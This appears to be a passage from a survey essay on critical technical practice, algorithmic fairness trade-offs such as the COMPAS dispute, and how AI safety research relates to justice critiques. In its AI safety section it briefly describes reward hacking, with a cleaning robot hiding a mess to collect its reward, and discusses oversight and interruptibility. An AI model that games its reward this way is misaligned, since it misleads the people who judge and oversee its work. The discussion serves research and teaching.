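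### A content filter, worked through

Suppose a company runs a discussion forum, and its engineers are planning a filter to delete toxic comments. They will pay people to label comments as toxic or harmless, train a classifier on the labels, and launch it if it matches the labels 95% of the time.

The engineers begin with the word "toxic". It ordinarily describes a comment's effect on its readers, but in the plan it means that most labellers ticked a box when shown the comment by itself. The engineers then collect real episodes from the forum and find that the labels don't record who is speaking to whom. In one episode, a gay man greets a friend with a word that would be an insult from a stranger. In another, a woman quotes a threat she received in order to report it.

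Earlier hate-speech detectors labelled Black and queer vernacular as toxic, so the team predicts that its filter will delete harmless comments by the same groups. It then checks whether its test would reveal this, and finds that it would not. Suppose the test set has 10,000 comments and the filter gets 500 wrong, which meets the 95% target. If 300 of the comments are harmless ones in Black American English and the filter deletes 120 of them, its error rate for that group is 40%, compared with just under 4% for everyone else. The overall error rate doesn't reveal this failure because the group's comments make up only 3% of the test set.

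The team changes the design in response to these answers. Labellers now see the preceding conversation, some of them speak the dialects concerned, and they mark threats, slurs and sexual content separately. The team records their disagreements instead of taking the majority vote it had planned. It sets a separate error limit for each group of speakers, sends doubtful comments to a human moderator, and lets users appeal. It also limits how much abuse a labeller has to read in a day, which the original plan did not mention.

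All this costs money and takes time. It may also let more abuse through, and much of it may be aimed at the people whose comments the first design would have deleted. The method reveals this conflict before launch, but it does not determine how much abuse to accept in exchange for fewer wrongful deletions.

### Later uses

Researchers in human–computer interaction took up Agre's idea early. *Reflective HCI Workshop* (Mateas, 2003) announced a meeting on it at the field's main conference the following year. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) present the most developed framework since then in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*. They think technical research has largely moved past Agre's original complaint, because in reinforcement learning, for example, a system learns by acting in its surroundings. But they think his demand that engineers open their own concepts to challenge still applies.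 They extend it to AI safety, which they believe should aim for public deliberation.

Dobbe and colleagues divide development into four activities and pair each with a dilemma. The last column of the table below applies their scheme to the content filter.

| Activity | Dilemma | In the content filter |
|---|---|---|
| Sociotechnical specification: agreeing what the system is for | Including more people, or settling the requirements | Which users help define "toxic", and when does the discussion stop? |
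| Featurization: choosing what the model can represent | Leaving something out, or representing it badly | Without knowing who is speaking, the model cannot recognise a reclaimed insult. To know, the company would have to record who is gay. |
| Optimization: tuning the model and testing it | Meeting the specification, or working in real use | Does agreement with the labels make the forum any better? |
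| Integration: running the system among people | Exit, or voice | Can a user whose comments vanish go elsewhere, or get the rule changed? |

The paper calls for a channel for dissent at each stage, and for keeping open the option of not building the system if people still disagree about what the model should represent. It describes its framework as conceptual and does not use it to build anything.

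Zhu, Sanches and colleagues (2025), in *The Centers and Margins of Modeling Humans in Well-being Technologies*, came closer to Agre's way of working by examining products they had used or helped to develop. One was Clue, an app that predicts menstrual periods from a user's last 12 cycles. Clue suggests that people with irregular cycles switch the predictions off, and recommends hiding irregular cycles from the data. Yet an earlier study of 267,209 people found irregular cycles in 22% of them. Zhu and colleagues suggest an app that would help users explore what makes their cycles vary, such as shift work or stress.

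Another case was a fitness app from the first author's project. It learned whether a user exercised more after seeing people who were more active or less active than she was, then showed her more of whichever group had that effect. The design assumed that her preference would stay the same even as the app changed the people she saw. Zhu and colleagues propose modelling the user and her surroundings as two agents that influence each other. This is the most useful result in the study because an engineer could build it and compare it with the original. However, they present their redesigns as speculation and say that findings from their own experience do not generalise.

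*Critical Technical Awakenings* (Malik and Malik, 2021) discusses writings in which computer scientists describe "waking up" from a narrow technical outlook, as Agre said he had. These accounts show that the change is possible but not how often it happens, since people who never woke up do not write about it. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman, whose criticism of planning had influenced Agre, worked with the computer scientists David Widder and Sireesh Gururaja on a 2024 study of military funding for AI. Gururaja built a search tool for US Defense Department grant calls from 2007 to 2023, and the three used it to argue that even "basic research" grants draw academics into preparing for war. Public Data Lab's *Pluralising critical technical practices* presents a journal issue on critical technical practice in digital research.

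### The scoping argument

Engineers object that they can build only what someone has specified, and that "examine your assumptions" is not a specification. It has no test for completion and could expand any project without limit. Agre heard a version of this scoping argument throughout his years in AI from colleagues who told him that if his ideas were better, he should write programs that beat theirs.

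Agre answered that the demand was rigged, because a critic had to express the alternative in the field's existing vocabulary, where it would look either familiar or meaningless. He added that if every paper had to present a working system, many sound criticisms would never appear. His argument is a good defence of criticism as a contribution to research, but it does not help a team working to a deadline.

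Fish and Stark (2021), in *Reflexive Design for Fairness and Other Human Values in Formal Models*, concede much of the complaint. They write that specific, reproducible methods for designing fair models hardly exist, and that most of the critical literature explains what goes wrong without saying what to do. They propose checking a model for value fidelity, appropriate accuracy, value legibility and value contestation. At a minimum, they require that the model bear a reasonable relation to the value it represents and that its use serve that value.

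The content filter example suggests a stronger reply, since the questions there produced requirements that an engineer could implement, including a new set of labels and a separate error limit for each group. Engineers can use this kind of critique even though it does not supply an algorithm, just as they work with customers who don't supply one.

The worry about endless expansion is harder to answer. Dobbe and colleagues propose that developers settle in advance any disagreement that would stop the system from operating successfully, and leave the others to the people affected. This limits the work, but somebody still has to decide what successful operation means, which was the whole dispute in the health-care case. Mohamed and colleagues' third tactic, political friendship, cannot be checked with an acceptance test. They would not expect it to be, since they offer their tactics as openings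 for further work, not as a conclusive method.

### Criticism on the payroll

The other objection is that companies will make critical technical practice less critical if they pay for it. Agre's own career gives this some support. He suspected that Pengi became popular partly because the US military had begun to want autonomous battlefield robots. Planning researchers took up the new techniques and were soon writing about "uncertain, unpredictable, or changing environments", while the philosophical criticism had much less effect. He could not rule out that military thinking had shaped his ideas from the start.

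Widder and Gururaja had similar experiences in industry. Microsoft Research hired Widder to find out why engineers were not using its guidance on responsible AI. Among other things, he asked them whether their managers supported them in acting on it. By his account, he was told that such questions introduced bias and that he needed more training in interviewing. Gururaja, then at a start-up, proposed checking a speech-recognition system for gender bias because it was trained on company earnings calls, in which most of the speakers were men. His manager told him that the company would act on the findings only if doing so improved the system's score on the same data.

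"Decolonial AI" is itself a mixed case. Its description of technology corporations as metropoles applies to DeepMind, where two of its authors worked. But the paper criticises the conduct of only two companies by name, Cambridge Analytica and Palantir.

Agre, however, insisted that money from an institution does not always buy agreement. A foundation set up to support military research paid for his first five years of graduate study, and it knowingly gave fellowships to students who opposed militarism. He read much of his phenomenology while on such funding. Gururaja also held a Defense Department grant while studying the department's grants. Both men, though, were at universities and had no product to release.

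Inside a company, the practice will probably survive where its findings also improve the product. A forum that deletes harmless comments loses users, so the filter team has a fair chance of getting its new labels. The team is much less likely to succeed if it concludes that the company should not build the filter at all.

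## Algorithmic fairness under the justice critique

The team building the content filter set a separate error limit for each group of speakers. This is one of many formal measures of fairness. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues) counts at least six kinds of fairness in criminal justice alone. A system usually cannot satisfy all of them, which researchers proved during an argument over COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend.

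In 2016 journalists at ProPublica studied COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, and found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as White people to have a high-risk score. Northpointe, which made the software, correctly replied that a high-risk score was equally reliable for both races, since about the same share of high-risk defendants in each group went on to reoffend.

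### Three measures in conflict

Suppose a tool flags defendants it predicts will be rearrested within two years. Three common measures compare its results for two groups, A and B.

- **Demographic parity:** the tool flags the same share of each group. P(flagged | A) = P(flagged | B).
- **Equal error rates:** among people who will not be rearrested, the tool wrongly flags the same share of each group (the false-positive rate). Among people who will be, it misses the same share (the false-negative rate). P(flagged | no rearrest, A) = P(flagged | no rearrest, B), and P(not flagged | rearrest, A) = P(not flagged | rearrest, B).
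- **Predictive parity:** a flag is equally reliable in both groups. P(rearrest | flagged, A) = P(rearrest | flagged, B).

Suppose groups A and B each have 100 people, and the police will rearrest 50 people in A and 20 in B. In both groups, the tool flags 80% of the people who will be rearrested, and 80% of the people it flags will be rearrested.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People the police will rearrest | 50 | 20 |
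| Correct flags | 40 | 16 |
| Wrong flags | 10 | 4 |
| People the police will not rearrest | 50 | 80 |
| False-positive rate | 10/50 = 20% | 4/80 = 5% |

Predictive parity holds and the false-negative rates match. But someone in A who will stay out of trouble is four times as likely to be flagged as their counterpart in B. Demographic parity fails too, because the tool flags 50 people in A and 20 in B.

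Tuning the tool cannot remove the conflict, as Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed with a short identity. Write p for the base rate, the share of a group that the police will rearrest. Write PPV for the share of flags that are correct, and FNR and FPR for the two error rates. In a group of N people, the tool makes p(1 − FNR)N correct flags. For each of these it makes (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, which is a quarter of a flag here. The wrong flags all fall on the (1 − p)N people whom the police will not rearrest, so

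FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

For group A this gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20%, and for group B 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5%. If PPV and FNR are the same in both groups, only the first term differs, which depends solely on the base rate. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) notes the exception of a tool that makes no false positives.

In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. Given those rates, any tool that met Northpointe's standard of fairness had to fail ProPublica's test to some degree. Longer criminal records did not explain the whole gap in false positives. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants, and still 1.72 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

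A similar result holds for risk scores that have no cut-off. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) set three conditions: a score must correspond to the same probability of reoffending in both groups, people who will reoffend must have the same average score in both, and so must people who will not. They proved that a method can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. It can come close to meeting all three only if one of those cases nearly holds. The proof applies however the scores are produced, even if a judge estimates risk by instinct.

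### Choosing which measure to give up

Justice-oriented critics argue that the choice among these measures is political. Chouldechova describes three options, and the worked example shows what each would cost.

The first option is to accept the table's unequal false-positive rates. The second is to keep flags equally reliable and cut group A's false-positive rate to 5%, but the tool would then find only 10 of the 50 people in A whom the police will rearrest. In the COMPAS data, the same change would mean missing about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffend. The third is to equalise both error rates. If they are 20% in both groups, the tool wrongly flags 16 people in B instead of four, and only half its flags there are correct. Chouldechova thinks unequal reliability may be the best choice in some cases, and a court could produce this by using a different cut-off for each group.

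Each option favours some people over others. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* suggests that predictive parity matters more to the decision-maker and error rates matter more to applicants. If a flag adds 12 months in custody, people in A who would have stayed out of trouble serve an average of 1.8 months more than their counterparts in B.

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) points out that mathematics cannot settle a conflict between definitions of fairness, because the right choice depends on the setting. When software screens job applications, a false positive leads to an unnecessary interview, while a false negative ends someone's chance at the job. In a criminal court, a false positive can keep someone locked up.

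Many fairness researchers accept this much. Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend a measure, and Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept. The remaining disagreement is over who should choose the measure. Selbst and colleagues worry that fairness researchers, who hear most from companies and other groups that already have access to them, will become "accidental kingmakers".

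### Where the base rates come from

The figures of 50 and 20 are based on arrests, and many crimes never lead to one. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some people in her data who appear not to have reoffended probably did.

Suppose 50 people in each group actually reoffend, but the police patrol A's streets more heavily and catch all 50 in A and only 20 in B. The tool flags 80% of the reoffenders in A but only 32% to 40% of those in B, depending on how many of the four flags counted as wrong in B were correct. The true false-positive rate in B is between 0% and 8%. The detection rates in the table looked equal because they were based on arrests instead of crimes. Since the true base rates are equal, the theorem no longer rules out a tool that is fair by all the measures, although nobody has the records needed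 to build one.

Critics can also accept that the counts are accurate and object to the injustice that produced them. Perhaps every number in the table is right, and 50 people in A do reoffend because bad schools and closed job markets left them with few alternatives. For such cases, *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) proposes asking whether the data would still be evidence in a world without the injustice. It compares a camera system that sends police to a crime in progress with an algorithm that forecasts crime from past patterns. Both may make more errors about minorities. The camera footage would still show a crime in a world without the injustice, but the forecast works only because injustice has shaped where crime happens.

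The test explains why one system can seem more unfair than another even when their errors are just as unequal. It helps less when a judge must decide today whether to release or detain someone and has an accurate forecast that fails the test.

### What the formal problem leaves out

Selbst and colleagues had worked on fairness themselves, and they name Agre among their forerunners. They argue that computer scientists usually treat a program as a box with inputs and outputs and ignore everything outside it. In their view, fairness is a property of a larger system, such as a court system or a job market, so nobody can establish it by examining the program alone. They describe five "abstraction traps".

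| Trap | The mistake | In the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Leaving out the people who act on the output | If a judge ignores half the flags in B and none in A, the gap in false positives grows from four times to eight times |
| Portability | Reusing a tool in a different setting | Flags that are 80% reliable in one county may be less reliable in the next, where residents may also care about a different disparity |
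| Formalism | Treating a formula as the full meaning of fairness | No figure in the table shows whether a defendant could challenge the score |
| Ripple effect | Ignoring how the tool changes the institution | Judges who see risk scores every day may come to give less weight to rehabilitation |
| Solutionism | Never asking whether the tool is needed | Housing or drug treatment might reduce rearrests without any score |

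An example from US employment law shows how formalism goes wrong. Regulators use an "80% rule" to spot hiring tests that select one group much less often than another, and computer scientists turned the rule into a fairness measure. In law, however, applying the rule is only the first step in a case. The employer can then argue that the test was related to the job, and the worker can reply that a less discriminatory test was available, but a program that checks only the ratio leaves out both arguments.

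The framing trap is the easiest to repair. A researcher can record what judges decide and calculate error rates for those decisions instead of for the flags. Selbst and colleagues recommend defining a system to include at least one technical and one social element. They concede that nobody can design for every social circumstance and give no rule for deciding when a model includes enough context.

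### Equal treatment in an unequal structure

Now suppose the tool predicts perfectly, flagging exactly 50 people in A and 20 in B. It makes no errors that could fall unequally on the two groups, and it meets all three of Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions. If the court detains everyone with a flag, it still detains two and a half times as many people from A as from B. If detention causes people to lose their jobs and homes, more of A may reoffend the following year, and the tool, still predicting perfectly, will flag them too.

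According to *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh used Iris Marion Young's theory of structural injustice to show that fairness research in its current scope does not accommodate such injustice. Anna Lauren Hoffmann, in "Where Fairness Fails" (2019), blames this limitation on habits that the field took from antidiscrimination law. Researchers look for a particular source of bias and study disadvantage, usually along one dimension at a time, but seldom ask how the same arrangements produce advantage for others.

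The fairness formulas are also symmetrical, so a 15-point gap between two groups counts the same whichever group is worse off, even if one group enslaved the other's ancestors. *Beyond "Fairness"* (2021) quotes Alex Hanna and colleagues, who object that making racial groups mathematically comparable denies the hierarchy between them.

A court can also change what happens to people who are flagged. Chouldechova mentions a federal risk tool meant to help officials reduce reoffending, where a high score can bring a benefit instead of a penalty. When a tool is used this way, the 10 people wrongly flagged in A receive help they did not need, and the difference between 20% and 5% matters much less. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) likewise seeks a way around the theorem by moving from formal to substantive fairness.

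Critics who take the structural claim too far would have to condemn any prediction whose results differ between groups, even one used to send more help to a group because more of its members need it. The objection is strongest when a prediction leads to punishment or exclusion that makes the original disadvantage worse.

### The groups being compared

So far we have assumed that A and B are the right groups to compare. Suppose 20 of the 50 people in A who will stay out of trouble are women, and these women receive nine of the 10 wrong flags. The false-positive rate is then 45% for the women and about 3% for the men, a difference that comparing A with B would not reveal.

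The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term "intersectionality" for the way systems such as racism and patriarchy combine. She showed that both the feminist and the civil rights movements had marginalised Black women. Fairness researchers often respond by calculating their measures for smaller subgroups. *Factoring the Matrix of Domination* (Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues, 2023) argues that this covers only part of Crenshaw's idea. She also wanted to know how institutions produce the inequality, so that people could change those institutions.

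Ovalle and colleagues reviewed 30 papers on AI fairness that cited scholarship on intersectionality. They checked each paper against six themes, including social power and social context, and found that authors overwhelmingly reduced intersectionality to fairness measures for subgroups. Authors who discussed power mostly considered only its role in the process of building AI. The finding is fairly robust because the scoring was generous. A paper counted as engaging with a theme if it answered just one of several questions, even implicitly. Ovalle and colleagues do not reject subgroup measures, which can expose problems within a particular group.

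Categories that work in one country may also fail in another. Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues argued this in "Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond" (2021), based on 36 interviews and an analysis of how Indian organisations use algorithms. Western research concentrates on race and gender, but people in India also face discrimination based on caste and religion. Adding a column for caste would not be enough, because about half the population had no internet access at the time and women often shared phones with relatives. A row of data might therefore describe several people, and the poorest might be missing altogether. Sambasivan and colleagues warn that adapting a model's fairness measures to India can be "window dressing" when the people the model harms have no contact with its makers.

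Selbst and colleagues cite the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich's earlier study of technology that failed in a new setting, in this case French light bulbs and generators in West Africa. The designers had not considered how villagers would share a generator or how people there paid for electricity.

In *Fairness Across Fields*, Valença and de Souza Santos (2026) report that several Uber drivers in Rio de Janeiro died in shootings after navigation software sent them through militia-controlled areas. They say no fairness metric captures how an algorithm interacts with local violence. That goes too far, since a company could count such incidents by district. But a team elsewhere would first have to know that militia territory mattered, and none of the three standard measures would lead it to check.

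### Replies from fairness researchers

Fairness researchers have tried to bring some of this missing context into their methods. Causal methods examine why two groups differ. One standard, counterfactual fairness, requires that the prediction about a person would have been the same had that person belonged to another race. A model built this way might discount arrests that result from heavier patrols. Interactive methods use people's judgements. In one developed by Christopher Jung and colleagues (2019), people say which pairs of cases deserve equal treatment, and the model learns to follow their answers. Mohamed and colleagues welcomed both approaches as attempts to add context.

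Causal methods, however, have trouble with social structures. *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (Tang, London and colleagues, 2025) explains that the usual causal models describe individuals one at a time. Raising one person's income also changes the neighbourhood, which affects everyone else in it, but the models typically assume no such effect.

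Tang and colleagues propose that auditors measure "social determinants", which are conditions that people share because they live in the same place or depend on the same institution, such as school funding per pupil. A postcode doesn't count as a social determinant because nobody can improve it. Standard fairness datasets often omit addresses, so researchers who rely on them cannot identify these conditions.

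They support the proposal with a model of college admissions in which minority applicants are concentrated in a poor region, and schooling depends on region rather than race. They conclude that a remedy based only on race can create new structural injustice. Extra places for minority applicants may go mostly to those from the rich region, at the expense of non-minority applicants from the poor one.

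Kasirzadeh, a leading critic, co-wrote the paper with fairness researchers. Their programme answers the complaint that fairness research cannot account for social structures, but an auditor who finds that A's schools receive less money still has to persuade someone to fund them. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* is more modest and considers structural injustice only as far as a system's own data can show it.

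Another reply is that critics need the measurements too. ProPublica based its complaint about COMPAS on a comparison of error rates, and Benjamin's argument about American medicine drew on a study of a health-care algorithm's scores. Without figures like the 20% and the 5%, people in group A would have only suspicions and individual stories, which institutions find easier to dismiss.

Without the tool, judges would still decide whom to detain and face the same trade-offs, and probably nobody would calculate their error rates. Chouldechova cites a large literature in which data-driven instruments tend to predict more accurately than professionals, and she urges people not to abandon these instruments "on the basis of negative headlines". This is a good argument against returning to unaided judgement, but it has two limits. Instruments trained on arrests are accurate at predicting arrests,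 which may be the wrong target. And some critics want courts to detain fewer people, which better prediction does not achieve by itself.

### The two literatures compared

Valença and de Souza Santos tried to measure how much the two sides differ by comparing 45 literature reviews on fairness in software engineering, published from 2017 to 2025, with 25 studies from the human sciences, published from 2016 to 2025.

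All 45 engineering reviews defined fairness as the absence of discrimination in how a system distributes results. Nineteen also defined it as a formal property of the system, and only seven listed a measure of intersectional fairness. In the human sciences, 23 of the 25 papers defined fairness as a political and historical matter, shaped by power and inequality. All 25 named reducing structural injustice as a benefit of fair technology. Ten argued that technical fairness work reproduces the hierarchies it claims to address, and seven held that people should refuse to build some technologies, such as surveillance systems.

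The selection of papers exaggerates the contrast. The human-sciences papers were chosen partly for criticising engineers' approaches to fairness, so their near-unanimous criticism is to be expected. The engineering papers were all reviews, which tend to repeat a field's standard definitions.

The figures for engineering are more informative because that search did not select for one side of the argument. Several of the reviews acknowledge that statistical methods do not address the root causes of discrimination, and the difficulty they mention most often is that fairness depends on context. Yet 39 of the 45 discuss changing the algorithm or model as a remedy, while only two discuss working out what fairness requires in a given project.

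## AI safety under the justice critique

Safety researchers study how to state what a system should do and then get it to do that. Working out what fairness requires in a given project is one case of this problem. According to Analytics India Magazine, researchers at DeepMind distinguish three specifications. The ideal specification is what people wish for, the design specification is the blueprint they build from, and the revealed specification is how the system behaves.

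Failures occur when the wish, the blueprint and the system's behavior don't match. DeepMind's example is King Midas, who wished to be rich and asked that everything he touched turn to gold. His food turned to gold too, as he had asked, so the gap was between the wish and the blueprint. The health-care algorithm had the same gap because it predicted cost instead of need. In other cases the blueprint is sound, but the system doesn't follow it.

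Amodei and colleagues had already described five problems that lead to such failures, using their office-cleaning robot:

- **Negative side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room, and nothing in its objective mentions vases.
- **Reward hacking:** it covers a mess with something it cannot see through, and collects its reward for a clean office.
- **Scalable oversight:** it should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but its owners don't have time to rule on every object.
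- **Safe exploration:** it may try out new ways of mopping, but must not try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift:** it learned to clean on a factory floor and uses the same harsh chemicals in an office.

The vase example shows how hard it can be to specify what designers want. They could penalise the robot for breaking the vase, but an office contains too many breakable things to list. They could penalise every change to the room, but then the robot would also try to stop other people from changing anything. Or they could compare the room with how it would look if the robot had stopped, but stopping may not be harmless if the robot is holding a heavy box.

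Amodei and colleagues expect an AI system's side effects to be bad on average because the world as it stands may already reflect human preferences. A justice-oriented critic would ask whose preferences it reflects. For example, a system built to change as little as possible would leave the racial gap in American medical spending in place.

The paper's introduction lists fairness with privacy, security and economics as work its authors strongly support, then turns to accidents as "another class of problem". Near the end, however, under the heading "Related Problems in Safety", the paper asks how to keep machine-learning systems from discriminating, and says that many of the topics listed there are closely related to accidents or overlap with them. It does not say which cases of discrimination are also accidents, but the health-care algorithm is surely one.

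### Who writes the specification

Mohamed and colleagues ask who has the power to write the specification, and want researchers to consider social safety together with technical safety. The two can conflict even when a company is trying to make its product safer. For example, Sama's labellers had to read descriptions of abuse so that ChatGPT would produce fewer of them.

Better technical guarantees would not settle who decides which effects of an AI system are acceptable. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes systems with three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a mathematical specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the system against both. Suppose a city ran its traffic lights this way, with a specification that limits the expected number of collisions. If the engineers left out air pollution, the system could send lorries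 past the same poor district all day without breaking its guarantee. A resident who complained could accept the proof and still want a say in what the specification covers.

A safety researcher could answer that an explicit specification, unlike an unwritten assumption, at least gives critics something to object to. This is a real advantage, though critics may need help reading the mathematics.

### The five problems and real accidents

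In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) applied the 2016 vocabulary to real failures. (Their workshop paper existed by 2020, when Mohamed and colleagues cited it.) They took three of the five problems and found cases that fit the definitions.

| Problem | Case | What the vocabulary describes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe exploration | An Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 | A car still in development did not identify a pedestrian outside a crosswalk | Managers could review how test drivers behaved, but rarely did |
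| Safe exploration | A Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck near Williston, Florida, in 2016 | The car did not distinguish the truck's white side from the sky | The driver relied too heavily on a system whose limits he did not understand |
| Negative side effects | The Netflix Prize, a contest to improve film recommendations, exposed subscribers' records | Pursuing accuracy damaged privacy | The company gained from a choice whose risks fell on subscribers |
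| Scalable oversight | IBM's Watson advised on cancer treatment at a Houston hospital | The system learned from guidelines and journal articles in place of patient records | Machine learning may have been the wrong tool for the task |

Safety researchers had terms for what happened in both car crashes. "Absent supervision" describes a system whose overseer is not paying attention, like the Uber driver, who was looking at a phone. "Safe interruptibility" means that a person can always override the system, as the Tesla driver could. Neither the Uber driver's presence nor the Tesla driver's ability to override the car prevented a crash. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the Uber crash in Tempe on the company's "inadequate safety culture" and listed overreliance on automation among the causes of the Tesla crash in Florida.

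The Netflix case is a different kind of failure. In the 2016 paper, a side effect is something the designer overlooked, but Raji and Dobbe point out that a company may foresee harm to less powerful people and go ahead anyway. Netflix subscribers could sue because American law protects video records unusually well. No similar law covers screen addiction, and companies have done much less about it. Amodei and colleagues do discuss harm to other people's interests and suggest systems that learn what those interests are, but Netflix didn't need such a system to know that people value their privacy.

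Watson cost the hospital $62 million over five years, and no doctor there trusted it enough to use it on patients. Raji and Dobbe illustrate its rigidity with a cancer drug that regulators approved based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors changed their guidelines for lung cancer, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. The example illustrates the limitation well, but it can't be why the hospital gave up on Watson, because the discovery dates from 2018 and a medical journal had already reported its break with IBM in 2017.

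Raji and Dobbe also count harms from making a system, such as underpaid labelling work and the energy used in training. The cleaning robot's designers would not find these harms by studying what the robot does.

Four cases chosen to fit the definitions cannot show how often the vocabulary is inadequate. They also do not show that it is useless, since a car that recognised the pedestrian would not have needed an attentive driver. The findings about the two crashes are stronger evidence than the rest because they came from accident investigators with no stake in this academic argument.

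### Errors shared with fairness research

In *AI Development for the Public Interest*, Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021) argue that safety and fairness researchers fall into the same traps. They compare both fields with research on robots and other machines that work among people. The central fear, they say, is extinction in safety research, inequality in fairness research and accidents in the third field. They then apply the five abstraction traps that Selbst and colleagues had described in fairness research.

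Self-driving cars illustrate the ripple-effect trap. Engineers include the cars' effects on traffic and road design as variables in their models, but they seldom ask whether self-driving cars should become the main way people travel. Safety theorists fall into the formalism trap when they use the perfectly rational agents of economics to represent people. Andrus and colleagues recommend going through the traps in reverse order, so that researchers first ask whether a technical solution is worth designing.

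They think fairness researchers pay more attention to history and to their critics, while safety researchers work at the most general level and look furthest ahead. That description is now dated. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) write in *What Is AI Safety?* that most technical safety work now consists of experiments on existing models. But a researcher who tests a model in isolation can still miss what happens when people start using it.

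### Lessons from earlier disasters

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) take this point much further in *Unsafe at any AUC*. (AUC is a common score for how well a model classifies.) They draw on safety science, which studies accidents in fields such as aviation and nuclear power and treats safety as a property of the whole system, including its managers, budgets and schedules. They think the AI industry has not learned six lessons from past disasters: organisations underestimate risk, reward people for ignoring it, rush, suppress bad news, assume that safe parts make a safe whole, and blame whoever was operating the system.

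Boeing's 737 MAX shows the danger of assuming that a system is safe because its parts are. Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem had already worked in a military tanker. The MAX version differed in important ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots, and fatal crashes followed. Kroll and colleagues see the same reasoning when a company tests a model for bias, toxicity and alignment and treats good scores as proof that its product is safe. Their criticism therefore applies to fairness measures as much as to alignment techniques.

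Kroll and colleagues return to the Uber crash as an example of how blame is assigned. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, although the automated system had also failed to identify the woman it hit. The paper uses the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system that he or she could barely control.

They classify the health-care algorithm as a failure of risk perception. They write that its developers worried about bias but did not see that the cost label concealed it. A critic on the team might have noticed, but Kroll and colleagues warn that appointing an official dissenter achieves little if managers can ignore her. NASA, for example, launched the space shuttle Challenger in the cold even though engineers had warned against it.

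Kroll and colleagues' best example of a warning backed by consequences comes from the technology industry. In site reliability engineering, a company decides in advance how much downtime it will accept, and once a service exceeds the limit, new features may have to wait. Executives can usually overrule this, but doing so brings extra burdens, including a written post-mortem. The arrangement suits companies because outages lose them money. Where harm falls on other people, Kroll and colleagues expect that regulators or the public will have to pressure companies to act.

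A collection of disasters cannot show how many organisations rushed and hid bad news without a disaster following. The paper partly addresses this by also drawing on research into organisations that run dangerous technology with few accidents. It is less persuasive when it rejects questions about risk from hypothetical future AI. It lists limited imagination about what could go wrong as one cause of disaster, and it includes among its remedies the "premortem", in which a team assumes that its project has failed and works out why. Researchers who study how people might lose control of an AI system can fairly say that they are doing the same thing.

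### Is unfairness a safety problem?

Kroll and colleagues count a lost social service as a harm and treat the health-care algorithm as a safety failure. Some safety researchers would say it belongs to another field. The argument for including it is short:

1. AI safety is the prevention of harm from AI systems.
2. Unfair decisions by AI systems harm people.
3. Preventing unfair decisions is therefore part of AI safety.

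Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the first premise. They count a project as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development or deployment of AI. They think many safety researchers would accept this definition if asked, but that these researchers often speak and act as though only catastrophes counted. Their examples include *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which describes the problem of AI safety as a threat to humanity's survival or its control over its own future.

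They give two reasons for the broad definition. First, the same causes produce small harms and large ones. A language model can write hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in its training text, so it makes little sense to assign them to different fields. Second, the name of a field affects who gets funding and whom politicians consult. If "safety" means catastrophe, politicians may not consult experts on discrimination.

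To support the practical reason, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine a research community that ranks projects purely by how much harm they are expected to prevent, and compare it with communities that accept only work on catastrophes or only engineering work. The community that ranks by harm prevented does best, but this is close to true by definition. Real funders have to guess how much harm a project will prevent, and may guess badly.

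In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) examined what safety researchers publish. In November 2023 they searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for papers on AI or machine learning that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers connected to 11 influential works, for a total of 2,783, and kept 383 after reading them. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, and only some of those papers discussed existential risk directly. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues the older engineering tradition of making technology reliable, and that researchers who doubt predictions of extinction belong in the field too.

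Their method favours this result. As they acknowledge, they left out most preprints and all the online forums where some communities do much of their work on catastrophic risk. They also had no search term for fairness or bias, and they excluded papers whose contribution was specific to one application, which could rule out a study of a single hospital algorithm. The review is good evidence that safety research extends well beyond extinction risk, but weak evidence about whether fairness belongs in that research.

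The second premise, that unfair decisions harm people, can itself depend on a judgement about fairness. The Black patients whom the health-care algorithm passed over were no worse off than if the hospital had offered no programme, since they would have had no extra nurse in either case. They were worse off only than they would have been under a programme that ranked patients by need. Most people would still call this a harm, but they must first judge what the patients were owed.

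Fairness and harm reduction can also conflict. The forum's content filter could meet a standard of equal error rates by misclassifying everyone's posts as often as it misclassified those of Black American English speakers, which would benefit no one.

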